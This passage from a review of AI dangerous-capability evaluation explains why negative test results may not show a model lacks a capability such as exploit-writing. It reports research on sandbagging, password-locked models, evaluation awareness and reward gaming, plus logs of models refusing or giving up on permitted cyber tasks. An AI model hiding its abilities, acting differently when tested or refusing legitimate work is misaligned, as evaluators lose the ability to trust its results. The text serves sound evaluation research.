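Running the same prompt again can also add little information about a model's average score. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) estimates that 256 samples per problem can be worth only about two independent observations of that average. This limit does not apply to someone who only wants to know whether any sample succeeds, because each new sample is another chance. Repetition is therefore a good way for an outside team to find a success, but it gives a developer little evidence that successes are rare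 across different prompts.

A report also has to count successes and attempts in the same unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not state how many of those responses were harmful. That number would have mattered more to users, because they receive individual responses.

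Counting is a more serious problem when an expert studies each failure before choosing the next prompt, because if the expert misunderstands the flaw at the start, all 100 prompts may fail for the same reason. Kaur counts such an adaptive campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

The developer in the running case ran three campaigns of 100 attempts. If the campaigns were adaptive, they count as three failures rather than 300, and the exact upper limit rises to 63%. This is a limit on the chance that a whole campaign succeeds, so it is not directly comparable with the 1% limit per attempt. But it may be more useful, because a real attacker would also learn from failures.

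### Tasks with several steps

Writing an exploit usually takes several steps, and testers often study them separately. For each step, they start the model with the earlier ones already complete and see whether it can do the next. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what a record with no successes on such tests implies about an attacker who keeps trying. The answer depends heavily on whether a failed attempt erases earlier progress.

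In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four steps. Using this example, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts, each a single try at one step, an attacker could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the answer is 169 attempts by their general formula, or 185 by a more exact computer calculation. If the attacker keeps each completed step, the answer is only 10.

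A model with an 8.8% chance of success at each step would fail all 40 runs about 2.5% of the time, so those failures only just rule it out. Over 100 attempts, it would have about a 0.5% chance of finishing the task if failure erased its progress, and a 98% chance if it did not. People who write exploits can normally save a working first stage while they retry the second, so the 98% figure is usually the relevant one.

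Even the limit of ten attempts assumes that the model does no better at a step it reaches by itself than at one the testers prepared, that there is no other route to the goal, and that the attempts share no hidden cause of success. If one good idea makes every step easy, a model that has it will complete them all, and multiplying the separate probabilities will make the whole task look much harder than it is.

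### Measuring how often a test detects the capability

Every calculation so far has needed a guess at how often a capable model would succeed under the test. A developer can measure this rate with positive controls, which are models already known to have the capability. Suppose a test campaign finds the capability in 9 of 10 such models and never finds it in a model that lacks it. A negative result is then ten times as probable for an incapable model as for a capable one.

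Software can make thousands of undirected attempts and still provide less evidence than one good campaign. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is high-risk fall by a factor of nine. Matching that evidence would take about 4,400 clean results from a fixed set of prompts that elicits harm at a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a high-risk model and 1 in 2,000 from an acceptable one.

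The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on both percentages. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of high-risk models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures would provide less evidence than one failure of the better procedure. Developers often report how frequently an attack succeeds, but that figure is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Kaur adds that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report the detection rate.

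Researchers can make controls with hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify the underperforming models. The password let the researchers confirm what each model could really do. The developer in the running case could train several models to write the exploits, lock that ability behind a password, and run its usual campaign on each model without the password.

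The number of controls limits what the developer can learn. Even if the campaign detected the capability in all ten, by the exact formula it could still miss up to 26% of capable models. Three independent campaigns with that miss rate would all miss a capable model less than 2% of the time. If all three tended to miss the same models, the combined miss rate could stay at 26%. The true rate could be higher still if the real model recognises tests and holds back more skilfully than the controls do.

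A detection rate also holds only for models about as capable as the controls. A testing campaign may always detect the ability to write exploits in a model that does it easily, but usually miss it in one that barely can. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) mathematically models how a test's sensitivity varies with the level of danger. The paper places danger on a single scale and takes the highest level that any test detects as its estimate of what the AI system can do. This estimate is a lower bound because the paper assumes that tests never give false alarms.

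In their illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold for concern is 5. The chance of missing that a system has crossed the threshold is e^(−S), where S is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. With a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level, a system at level 10 has an 8% chance of going unnoticed. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests, that chance rises to about 40%. Making the tests four times as sensitive below level 6 lowers it to about 10%, but only because those tests cover levels 5 to 6, just above the threshold. If the threshold is instead above the level where sensitivity drops, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

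## Finding out why a capable model may have failed the tests

Running more attempts reduces the effect of bad luck, but it doesn't correct a fault that affects every attempt. Suppose the developer in the running case gave its model no way to run the code it wrote. The model may then have had almost no chance of writing a working exploit, and the developer would learn little more from 3,000 failures than from 300. The calculated upper limit would fall from 1% to 0.1%, but it would apply only to a model that cannot run its code, and an attacker could easily give the model a way to do so.

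METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, sorts failures in its elicitation guidelines by how easily a tester could fix them. A "spurious" failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any task. For instance, a bug may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may submit an answer unchecked with most of its budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. METR also describes trade-offs, such as a habit of checking every step, which helps on some tasks but uses up the budget on others.

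METR wants testers to fix every spurious failure and repeat the run, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success gives a cautious estimate of the model's abilities, though nobody has seen the model succeed. METR called its categories informed guesses and had not yet done a full evaluation this way.

### Missing tools

A case from 2024 shows how much tools can matter. The buffer-overflow tasks in CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta, require a model to find an input that overruns a program's memory and makes the program print a score it could not otherwise reach. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence for the time being.

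Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model saw the program's source code and had to reply at once with the attack input. It could not reason in writing, run the program or revise an input that almost worked. In their framework, Project Naptime, the same model could reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps. Software checked whether the attack worked. GPT-4 Turbo's average score rose to 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

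| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The first two columns come from Glazunov and Brand's repeat of Meta's test, which gave GPT-4 Turbo 0.02 instead of 0.05.

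The rise from 5% to 71% was in the average score on a test that gives partial credit, so Barnett and Thiergart are not quite right to describe it as a rise in the share of vulnerabilities exploited. A model earned 0.50 on a task if the length of its input fell within a particular four-byte range, which could happen by luck. Every success that Glazunov and Brand got from the original prompt was of this kind, so they expected its score to level off at around 0.50 however often they repeated it, which is lower than the score from a single attempt with tools.

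The tools made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It may have lacked the capability, or it may have failed because the instructions never said that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve too, but did not report testing this. Naptime also changed the reasoning, the tools and the feedback all at once, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

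Part of an increase in score may come from something other than greater skill. On a second group of tasks, in which the model must crash a program by corrupting its memory, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then found and removed an unintended easy way to crash some of these programs, after which the score was 0.55. On the corrected tasks, adding software that makes memory errors register reliably as crashes also raised the original prompt's score from 0.12 to 0.26, without giving the model any help.

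In 2024, Glazunov and Brand thought such systems needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. The systems have since made that progress. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system. The news site Help Net Security reported that by May, Anthropic and its partners had identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of its cyber test suites. The Naptime scores are now useful only for comparing two ways to test the same model.

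### Broken tools and unsuitable scaffolds

A capable model can fail a test because it is unable to use the tools it was given. Testers run a model inside a scaffold, software that gives it instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of logs of such runs and collected similar findings from testing organisations. In many evaluations, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. In one cyber evaluation, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. On SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs, better scaffolds improved the scores of leading models by up to 20%.

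Even a scaffold that works correctly can lower a model's performance. AI companies increasingly train their models to work with the company's own scaffold, so a model may do worse in the open-source scaffold that an outside tester uses. The scaffold's instructions can also conflict with the benchmark's. In one evaluation, the benchmark's instructions required the model to abstain in some cases, while the scaffold's instructions encouraged it to return as much information as possible.

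When a run fails with a tool error, the tester has to fix the tool and run the task again, because the model might have failed anyway. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is meant to catch such problems early. Researchers establish a baseline and run a small pilot study, then fix the worst failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and try prompting techniques that might help. They report which changes made a difference and which didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the ineffective ones. AISI cites research estimating that good elicitation improves a model about as much as using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

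### Budgets that run out

Testers usually stop a run after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens that AI systems needed on 289 cyber and software tasks with the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person a minute requires thousands of tokens, an hour-long task requires millions, and a week's work requires billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

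Running more attempts doesn't help if each one is too short to complete the task. Suppose the developer in the running case limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, as AISI did in earlier tests, and the exploit needs 30 million. All 300 attempts would fail, and so would 3,000. Those 300 attempts would use 750 million tokens, enough for 15 attempts of 50 million each, any of which might have succeeded.

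When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes of human work to about four hours. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Folkerts and colleagues that found the same pattern in multi-step cyberattacks, up to 50 million tokens.

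A token limit is reasonable if the attacker in the claim would face it too. But AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average. At that price, the data analyst in the developer's narrower claim could buy 100 runs with $1,000, and the developer could repeat all 300 of its attempts for about $3,000. Neither the attacker's budget nor the cost of testing would justify a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

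Larger budgets don't always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They also summarised the earlier part of a run when it grew too long for the model to read at once, and let the model submit several answers.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
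|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the usual limits were already generous. McFadyen and colleagues also looked at two sets of cyber tests. On one, a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

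A flat curve shows that more tokens do not help with that method. On HealthBench, extra tokens added almost nothing, but letting a model submit further answers raised its success rate by 14 points. Feedback can also matter. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 9 points when the model was not told whether its earlier answers were right, and 25 points when it was. Some of that gain may come from having more guesses. But someone writing an exploit normally gets the same feedback by running the exploit, so a test that withholds feedback is harder than the real task.

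When a model scores zero at every budget, it may lack the capability, or every budget may have been too small. Giving credit for partial progress can help distinguish the two. If a model completes 10 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones on a small budget and 20 on a larger one, it has not yet reached its limit, even though it failed the task both times.

### Refusals scored as failures

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 logs from nine models, each of which made ten attempts at 71 cyber tasks. One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It typed apologies into the answer-submission tool, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, and the test scored them as wrong answers. AISI decided it could not say whether the model could do the tasks it had refused.

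Other models began the work and then gave up. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or wrote instructions for someone else to follow. One wrote a long message to "My dearest friend" explaining that the obstacle was insurmountable. Some of these models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for a tool call in nearly every one. AISI did not rerun the tests with these problems fixed, so nobody knows how many more tasks the models would have solved.

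A refusal doesn't show that a model is unable to do a task. If the model in the running case refused in 90 of its 300 attempts, the developer has only 210 negative results, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 1% to 1.4%. This change is small if the refusals were random, but if they were all on the most dangerous tasks, the developer has no evidence about those tasks. Refusals are usually easy to see in the logs, unlike sandbagging, which a model may try to hide.

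### Faulty tasks and grading

Sometimes a model does the task correctly but the test marks it wrong. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug lowered the result of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on a set of software tasks called HCAST. On CORE-Bench, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's result by 17%.

The researchers found a much larger error in tau-Bench Airline, in which a model acts as an airline's customer service agent. Its main measure, pass^5, estimates how often a model would succeed at the same task five times out of five. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones, and used these to develop a procedure for finding faults. Language models applied the procedure to the logs, and people checked the results.

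Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline policy the model had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The models did not solve any more tasks in the second calculation. The two averages imply that they scored about 1.6% on the faulty half, and leaving that half out nearly doubled the average. Starting with the tasks that models fail could bias the review, because a reviewer may find more to criticise in a hard task than in an easy one. If the researchers removed some tasks that were hard but fair, 40.0% is too high. However, a separate review by Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which the researchers had also judged faulty, so most of the faults are probably genuine.

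Pass^5 is also a poor basis for claiming that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds in 80% of its attempts at a task has only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row. An airline may reasonably want a customer service agent that succeeds all five times, but an attacker with five attempts may need only one success.

### Results from older models

A developer may also cite published research to support an inability claim. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It compared the models with the best one available at the time of the test, using the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, and this gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 7.9 points below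 the later and larger Claude Opus 4.5.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Fewer than one in five full-text papers gave the date of the test, so the audit usually had to estimate it. For the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model in the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Many papers did not report settings that affect performance. Among full-text papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% stated whether it was on. *Frontier Lag* shows how losses from such settings could combine. If each of nine settings preserved 95% of a model's performance and the effects multiplied, 63% would remain. At 90% each, 39% would. Real settings interact, so these figures are only illustrative.

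The audit did not repeat any of the tests, and a newer model might fail them too. But a paper about an old model tested without reasoning or tools cannot show that a current model lacks a capability. A company can create a similar problem by testing one version of a model and releasing a stronger one. METR asks testers who have several versions of a model or scaffold to use whichever performs best.

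### Checking a negative result

A reader who wants to know whether to trust a negative result should ask the testers for:

1. The exact version of the model, the date of the test, the tools and the reasoning settings.
2. The limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, with scores at several budgets.
3. The number of answers the model could submit, and what it learned after each one.
4. Evidence that the tasks are solvable with the tools provided, and the score of a well-understood older model on the same test.
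5. A written reason for each failure, and a list of any runs that the testers excluded or repeated. METR regards a much lower score after such changes as evidence of manipulation.
6. The logs themselves, or access to them for an independent reviewer.

Several signs in the logs suggest that the fault is in the test:

| Sign | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The same tool error recurs, or a file or package is missing | Broken test environment | Repair it and run the task again |
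| Runs end at the limit while the model is still making progress | Budget too small | Raise the limit until progress stops |
| The model apologises, asks for help or stops using tools | Refusal or early surrender | Change the prompt, or use a version without refusal training |
| The log contains little or no reasoning although the setting is on | Setting not working | Correct it and run the task again |
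| The model fails easy tasks as well as hard ones | Poor elicitation | Review the prompt and scaffold |
| Stronger models fail a task more often than weaker ones | Faulty or ambiguous task | Solve the task by hand and compare the answer key |
| The model's work looks correct but scores zero | Grading error | Have a person mark it again |

METR suggests some ways to tell a spurious failure from a real one. A failure is probably spurious if the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction, and an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it. A failure is better evidence of inability if the model understood the task, had working tools and plenty of budget, tried several approaches and still got the technical substance wrong.

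Reading a random sample of the logs can expose a common fault. If a reviewer reads 30 of the developer's 300 logs and finds no fault, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on the share of logs that contain one. Software can search the rest for refusals and error messages. AISI also used a language model to look for particular kinds of statement, which cost about £30 per statement for 90 long logs. People still need to check what such a search finds. In the tau-Bench study, GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty tasks, but also 12 that the researchers considered sound.

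Finally, METR wants testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally to let another team try to improve it. In the running example, the outside team has already tried. If its successful run depended on a debugger that the developer's model never had, the developer should add one and repeat its 300 attempts before claiming anything about how rarely the model succeeds.

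## Arguing for an upper limit on capability

Adding the debugger would correct the one fault that the outside team happened to expose. The developer would still need a reason to think that no other tool, prompt or training run would make its model write exploits regularly. Researchers disagree about whether testing can ever provide such an upper bound on capability.

### The argument that tests cannot set a ceiling

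Barnett and Thiergart think it cannot. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A test measures what a model does with the elicitation that the testers chose.
2. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether that elicitation was the best possible.
3. Better elicitation often turns up later, and it can make a large difference, as Project Naptime's tools did. On other benchmarks, scores for the same model have climbed steadily as people improved the software around it.
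4. A model can also learn from what it reads during a task. One that narrowly fails every part of an attack might pick up enough along the way to complete it.
5. A failed test is therefore not, by itself, strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

They call this limit fundamental, because more testing of the same kind would not remove it.

The first four points are hard to deny. *The Evals Gap* (2024), by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for developers and governments, likewise concludes that testers cannot measure "how hard we tried" or use tests to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. But a footnote adds that failing to find a capability is still some evidence that the model lacks it.

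The weak step is from the fourth point to the fifth. We cannot infer, just because a better method might exist, how likely anyone is to find it or how much it would improve performance. Nobody has shown that they elicited the best possible performance from GPT-2, an early predecessor of today's models, yet Clymer and colleagues can reasonably call it unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it is so far from being able to do anything dangerous.

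A developer can also give a probability instead of claiming that a model "cannot" do something. It might forecast that an attacker with $1 million and two years has at most a 5% chance of getting the model past a stated score. Researchers would base the forecast on how much earlier models gained from extra work and spending, fitting a trend to those gains and extending it. Large past gains would then raise the forecast limit, but would not rule out setting one. The forecast could still be too low if a new technique adds more than the trend allows, so the forecaster needs a record of accurate forecasts.

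The limit can also be defined relative to a specified attacker. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle establish such a limit for misuse, if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They do not extend this to a model that acts on its own initiative, since it might use abilities that no human tester discovered.

### What a finite test can certify

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski ask when results on some tasks can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. If the tasks arise at random in several environments, a sample can sometimes certify performance in all of them. The number of tests required depends on the χ²-radius, which measures how far the environments differ from a common centre. But testers who see only inputs and outputs cannot in general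 certify that a model follows a rule in every case. This holds even for small Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates.

For example, a few hundred gates are enough to build a circuit that outputs 0 for every input except one 100-bit password. A tester who doesn't know the password could try a billion of the roughly 10^30 possible inputs and would almost certainly see only zeros, just as they would from a circuit that always outputs 0.

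Wu and colleagues are mainly concerned with certifying that a model has a capability such as arithmetic. To have learned a rule, the model must get every case right, so one wrong sum refutes the claim. With a dangerous capability, the claim that must hold in every case is that the model lacks it. Their result therefore suggests that no finite test can certify that no method would get the model to do something dangerous, though a test may be able to certify the model's success rate on a stated mix of prompts.

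### A margin between the result and the threshold

Clymer and colleagues advise developers to show a margin of safety. Testers build easier versions of the dangerous task, or split it into skills, and find the hardest version that the model can do. The margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and the dangerous task itself. The developer then argues that improvements in scaffolding, and anything the model learns in use, will be too small to close the gap before the next round of tests.

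In the running case, the testers could ask the model to crash the program, then to control what the program writes to memory, then to run code of the attacker's choosing. A model that can't cause a crash is far from a working exploit and one that reliably controls the memory is close, but both would score 0 out of 300 on the full task, so the developer can't tell them apart from the original record.

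The argument assumes that a model finds the tasks hard in the same order as people do, and that later gains will be smaller than the margin. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that easier skills must appear first, since one improvement in elicitation could bring out the easy and the hard skill together. The gains can also be large. In the AI Security Institute's tests, raising the token limit alone let one model usually complete tasks about six times as long. A margin measured in task length would have had to be larger than that to allow for the higher token limit alone.

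Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of argument as potentially strong but expect it to stop working as models improve. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too, leaving no margin between its abilities and a dangerous level. OpenAI's Astra already has no such margin in cybersecurity.

A success at the full task would refute the claimed upper limit for that model, and a success at an intermediate task would narrow the margin. The most informative result would be a working exploit from a model that still fails to produce simple crashes, because it would show that the testers had ranked the tasks wrongly. That would undermine every other margin measured on the same scale.

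### Testers with more access than attackers

A developer can give its testers advantages that no customer has, such as a version of the model without safety training, permission to fine-tune it, and unpublished tools. If the testers still can't get the model to produce an exploit, customers without these advantages probably can't either. Clymer and colleagues ask only that the testers be "sufficiently competitive" with the attackers, not that they find the best possible method.

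In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test each model before and after adding safeguards. The version without safeguards should comply with every request. Its results approximate what an attacker who bypassed the safeguards could achieve, though Bowen and colleagues still regard them as a lower bound.

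An early 2025 review of company reports found that several companies had given testers less access than an attacker could get. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards in place, while its cloud service let customers fine-tune the model on any data they liked. Meta described some of its tests as "without guardrails", but the models in those tests still refused requests. Outside testers mostly had the same version as the public. Negative results from tests like these cannot support an upper limit on capability that depends on testers having an advantage over attackers.

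Even an advantage in access may not be enough, because users far outnumber testers. Apollo Research observed in 2024 that users had broken the safeguards of almost every recent model within hours or days of release, although the companies had presumably tried to do so themselves. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to outperform amateurs but not necessarily states, whose abilities are secret and therefore hard to assess. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can also fine-tune it and remove its safeguards, which eliminates most of the testers' advantage.

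The strongest evidence against this bound is therefore a success by someone with few resources. If the outside team in the running case were ordinary customers using the public model on a smaller budget than the developer's testers had, their exploit would refute the bound. If they had the weights and used a fine-tuned copy, the bound could still hold, but the developer would have to explain why nobody else could get the weights.

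### Fine-tuning for the dangerous task

A model may fail because it refuses, misreads the format or has never seen an example of the task. Further training can correct all three problems at once. Clymer and colleagues described supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked examples, as the gold standard for arguing that a model lacks a capability. The testers do the proxy tasks themselves, train the model on records of their work, and repeat the test. The developer in the running case could have its security staff write exploits for 50 similar flaws, train the model on those exploits, and then give it another 300 attempts on flaws it has not seen.

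If the model still fails, Clymer and colleagues consider this strong evidence that it cannot do the task by any approach represented in the examples. They give less weight to a failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. A model that never tries the right approach gets no reward for it and so may never learn it.

Supervised fine-tuning can also miss a capability. The examples may be too few or too similar, the training may go wrong for technical reasons, or the model may be able to do the task in a way the examples don't show. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training. Barnett and Thiergart add that people cannot write examples of something no person knows how to do. This matters more now that models find flaws human experts had missed for years.

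*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) was the first paper to test the method on models with deliberately hidden abilities. Each model imitated a much weaker one unless given a password, and the researchers tried to recover its full ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the examples were often wrong, or too unlike anything the model could imitate, the researchers could not fully recover the ability, however many examples they used.

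Reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability from poor examples, as long as they were not too poor and there was a way to recognise good answers. This method suits exploits because testers can check automatically whether they work.

Suppose the developer fine-tunes its model, gets 300 more failures, and then learns that the outside team succeeded with an ordinary prompt. This would be very damaging to the method, because fine-tuning should have brought out anything that a prompt could. An exploit that uses a technique absent from the 50 examples would be less damaging. It would show that the examples were too narrow, and the developer could add the technique and try again.

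### Models that hide what they can do

A person with normal vision can pretend to be colour-blind, but a colour-blind person can't read the hidden number on a test plate by pretending to see it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a similar result for AI testing. A model that can draw every distinction its examiner draws, and some finer ones, can act as if it had only the examiner's level of discrimination, whereas an examiner who tests for a distinction will eventually catch a model that misses it. Nobody can therefore detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model from behaviour alone, so a developer who relies on behaviour alone to argue that a model lacks a capability must assume the model is cooperating.

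The theorem assumes that the model keeps up the imitation. In Mahran's framework, a fine-tuned model counts as a different agent, and it may no longer imitate anything. Experiments would have to show whether fine-tuning ends the imitation.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Cedar, to reproduce the answers of an 8-billion-parameter one, which it did very closely. A second model, Oak, held back only on capture-the-flag exercises. Three others were harmless, although two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. After 160 hours without permission to train the models, the opposing team had judged one of the five correctly. It declared Cedar the only one fit to release. It also gave a 95% probability of sandbagging to a harmless model that was the small Llama padded with layers that did nothing, partly because the team expected better results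 from a model of that size.

The team then had 80 more hours and permission to train. It caught Cedar, but judged only two of the five correctly overall. It ran out of time to try the method on Oak's exercises, but a later analysis showed that the method would have worked.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, changed the models' internal activity without retraining them. They compared a model's activity when it answered honestly with its activity when it held back, and found a direction in which the two differed. They then set the activity along that direction to its honest value. Accuracy barely changed until the activity had moved about 60% of the way to that value, and then rose sharply. This helps explain why earlier researchers, who had only nudged the activity, reported that such methods fail.

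*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, from the same 2026 conference as Wu and colleagues' work, covers the case where the only available teachers are weaker than the model. The researchers trained a capable model to hold back on mathematics, science and programming problems, then tried to recover its performance using weaker models.

| Technique | Experiment | Result |
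|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Unreliable: some harmless models gained more than Cedar |
| Training the model not to refuse | *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | No gain in Cedar or Oak |
| Training on one correct example of a different task | *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Useful against Cedar's broad sandbagging, but not against selective sandbagging like Oak's |
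| Training on one correct example of the same task | *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Full recovery in both |
| Adding random noise to the model | Le and colleagues | Failed on all 11 password-locked models |
| Setting internal activity to its honest value | Le and colleagues | Recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance in the same 11 models |
| Reinforcement learning with weak supervision | *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* | Almost always led the model to game the reward |
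| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers, then reinforcement learning | *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* | Full recovery, if the model could not tell training from deployment |

Fine-tuning on correct examples has the best record overall, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes it as the most widely adopted method. It was less good at identifying which models were sandbagging, because harmless models sometimes improved too, by as much as ten percentage points on a science test. But a developer who wants an upper bound can use the score after training whether the model had been hiding its ability, had misunderstood the task or had just learned something new.

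That score may overstate what the model was hiding. Training would have raised Oak's result by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Overestimating is the cautious error in a safety argument, though it could lead a developer to restrict a harmless model.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* included only two sandbagging models in its main game, both made from the same original model. Even if those two had been a random sample, recovering both would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%, by the exact formula for a clean record. The paper also warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that has its own reasons for holding back.

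Le and colleagues' method needs a sample of honest behaviour for comparison. For the 11 locked models, they got this sample by using the password, which a tester facing a real sandbagger would not have. The comparison carried over between subjects, so that honest answers to school science questions were enough to unlock hazardous knowledge, but not between models that had learned to hold back in different ways. The method recovered only 44% of the hidden performance in one model from an earlier study, and it failed on models with "circuit-breaking", a safety technique that diverts the model's internal activity every time it runs.

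The hardest requirement to meet may be that the model cannot tell training from deployment. A model that can tell them apart can do well during training and hold back again afterwards. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed awareness of being tested 1–2% of the time, compared with 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* points out that the weak-supervision experiments used short, single-step tasks, while a long programming job gives a model many more chances to make a deliberate mistake that looks honest.

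If a model fails a test after fine-tuning meant to rule out sandbagging, but later succeeds at the same task in ordinary use, that one success would refute the developer's claim that the model lacks the capability. It would also cast doubt on every other safety case that relies on the same training method, even for models that have never shown the capability.

### Worst-case fine-tuning of open-weight models

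When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further, and the developer can't withdraw it. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models for some years. Before release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of over $1 million, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

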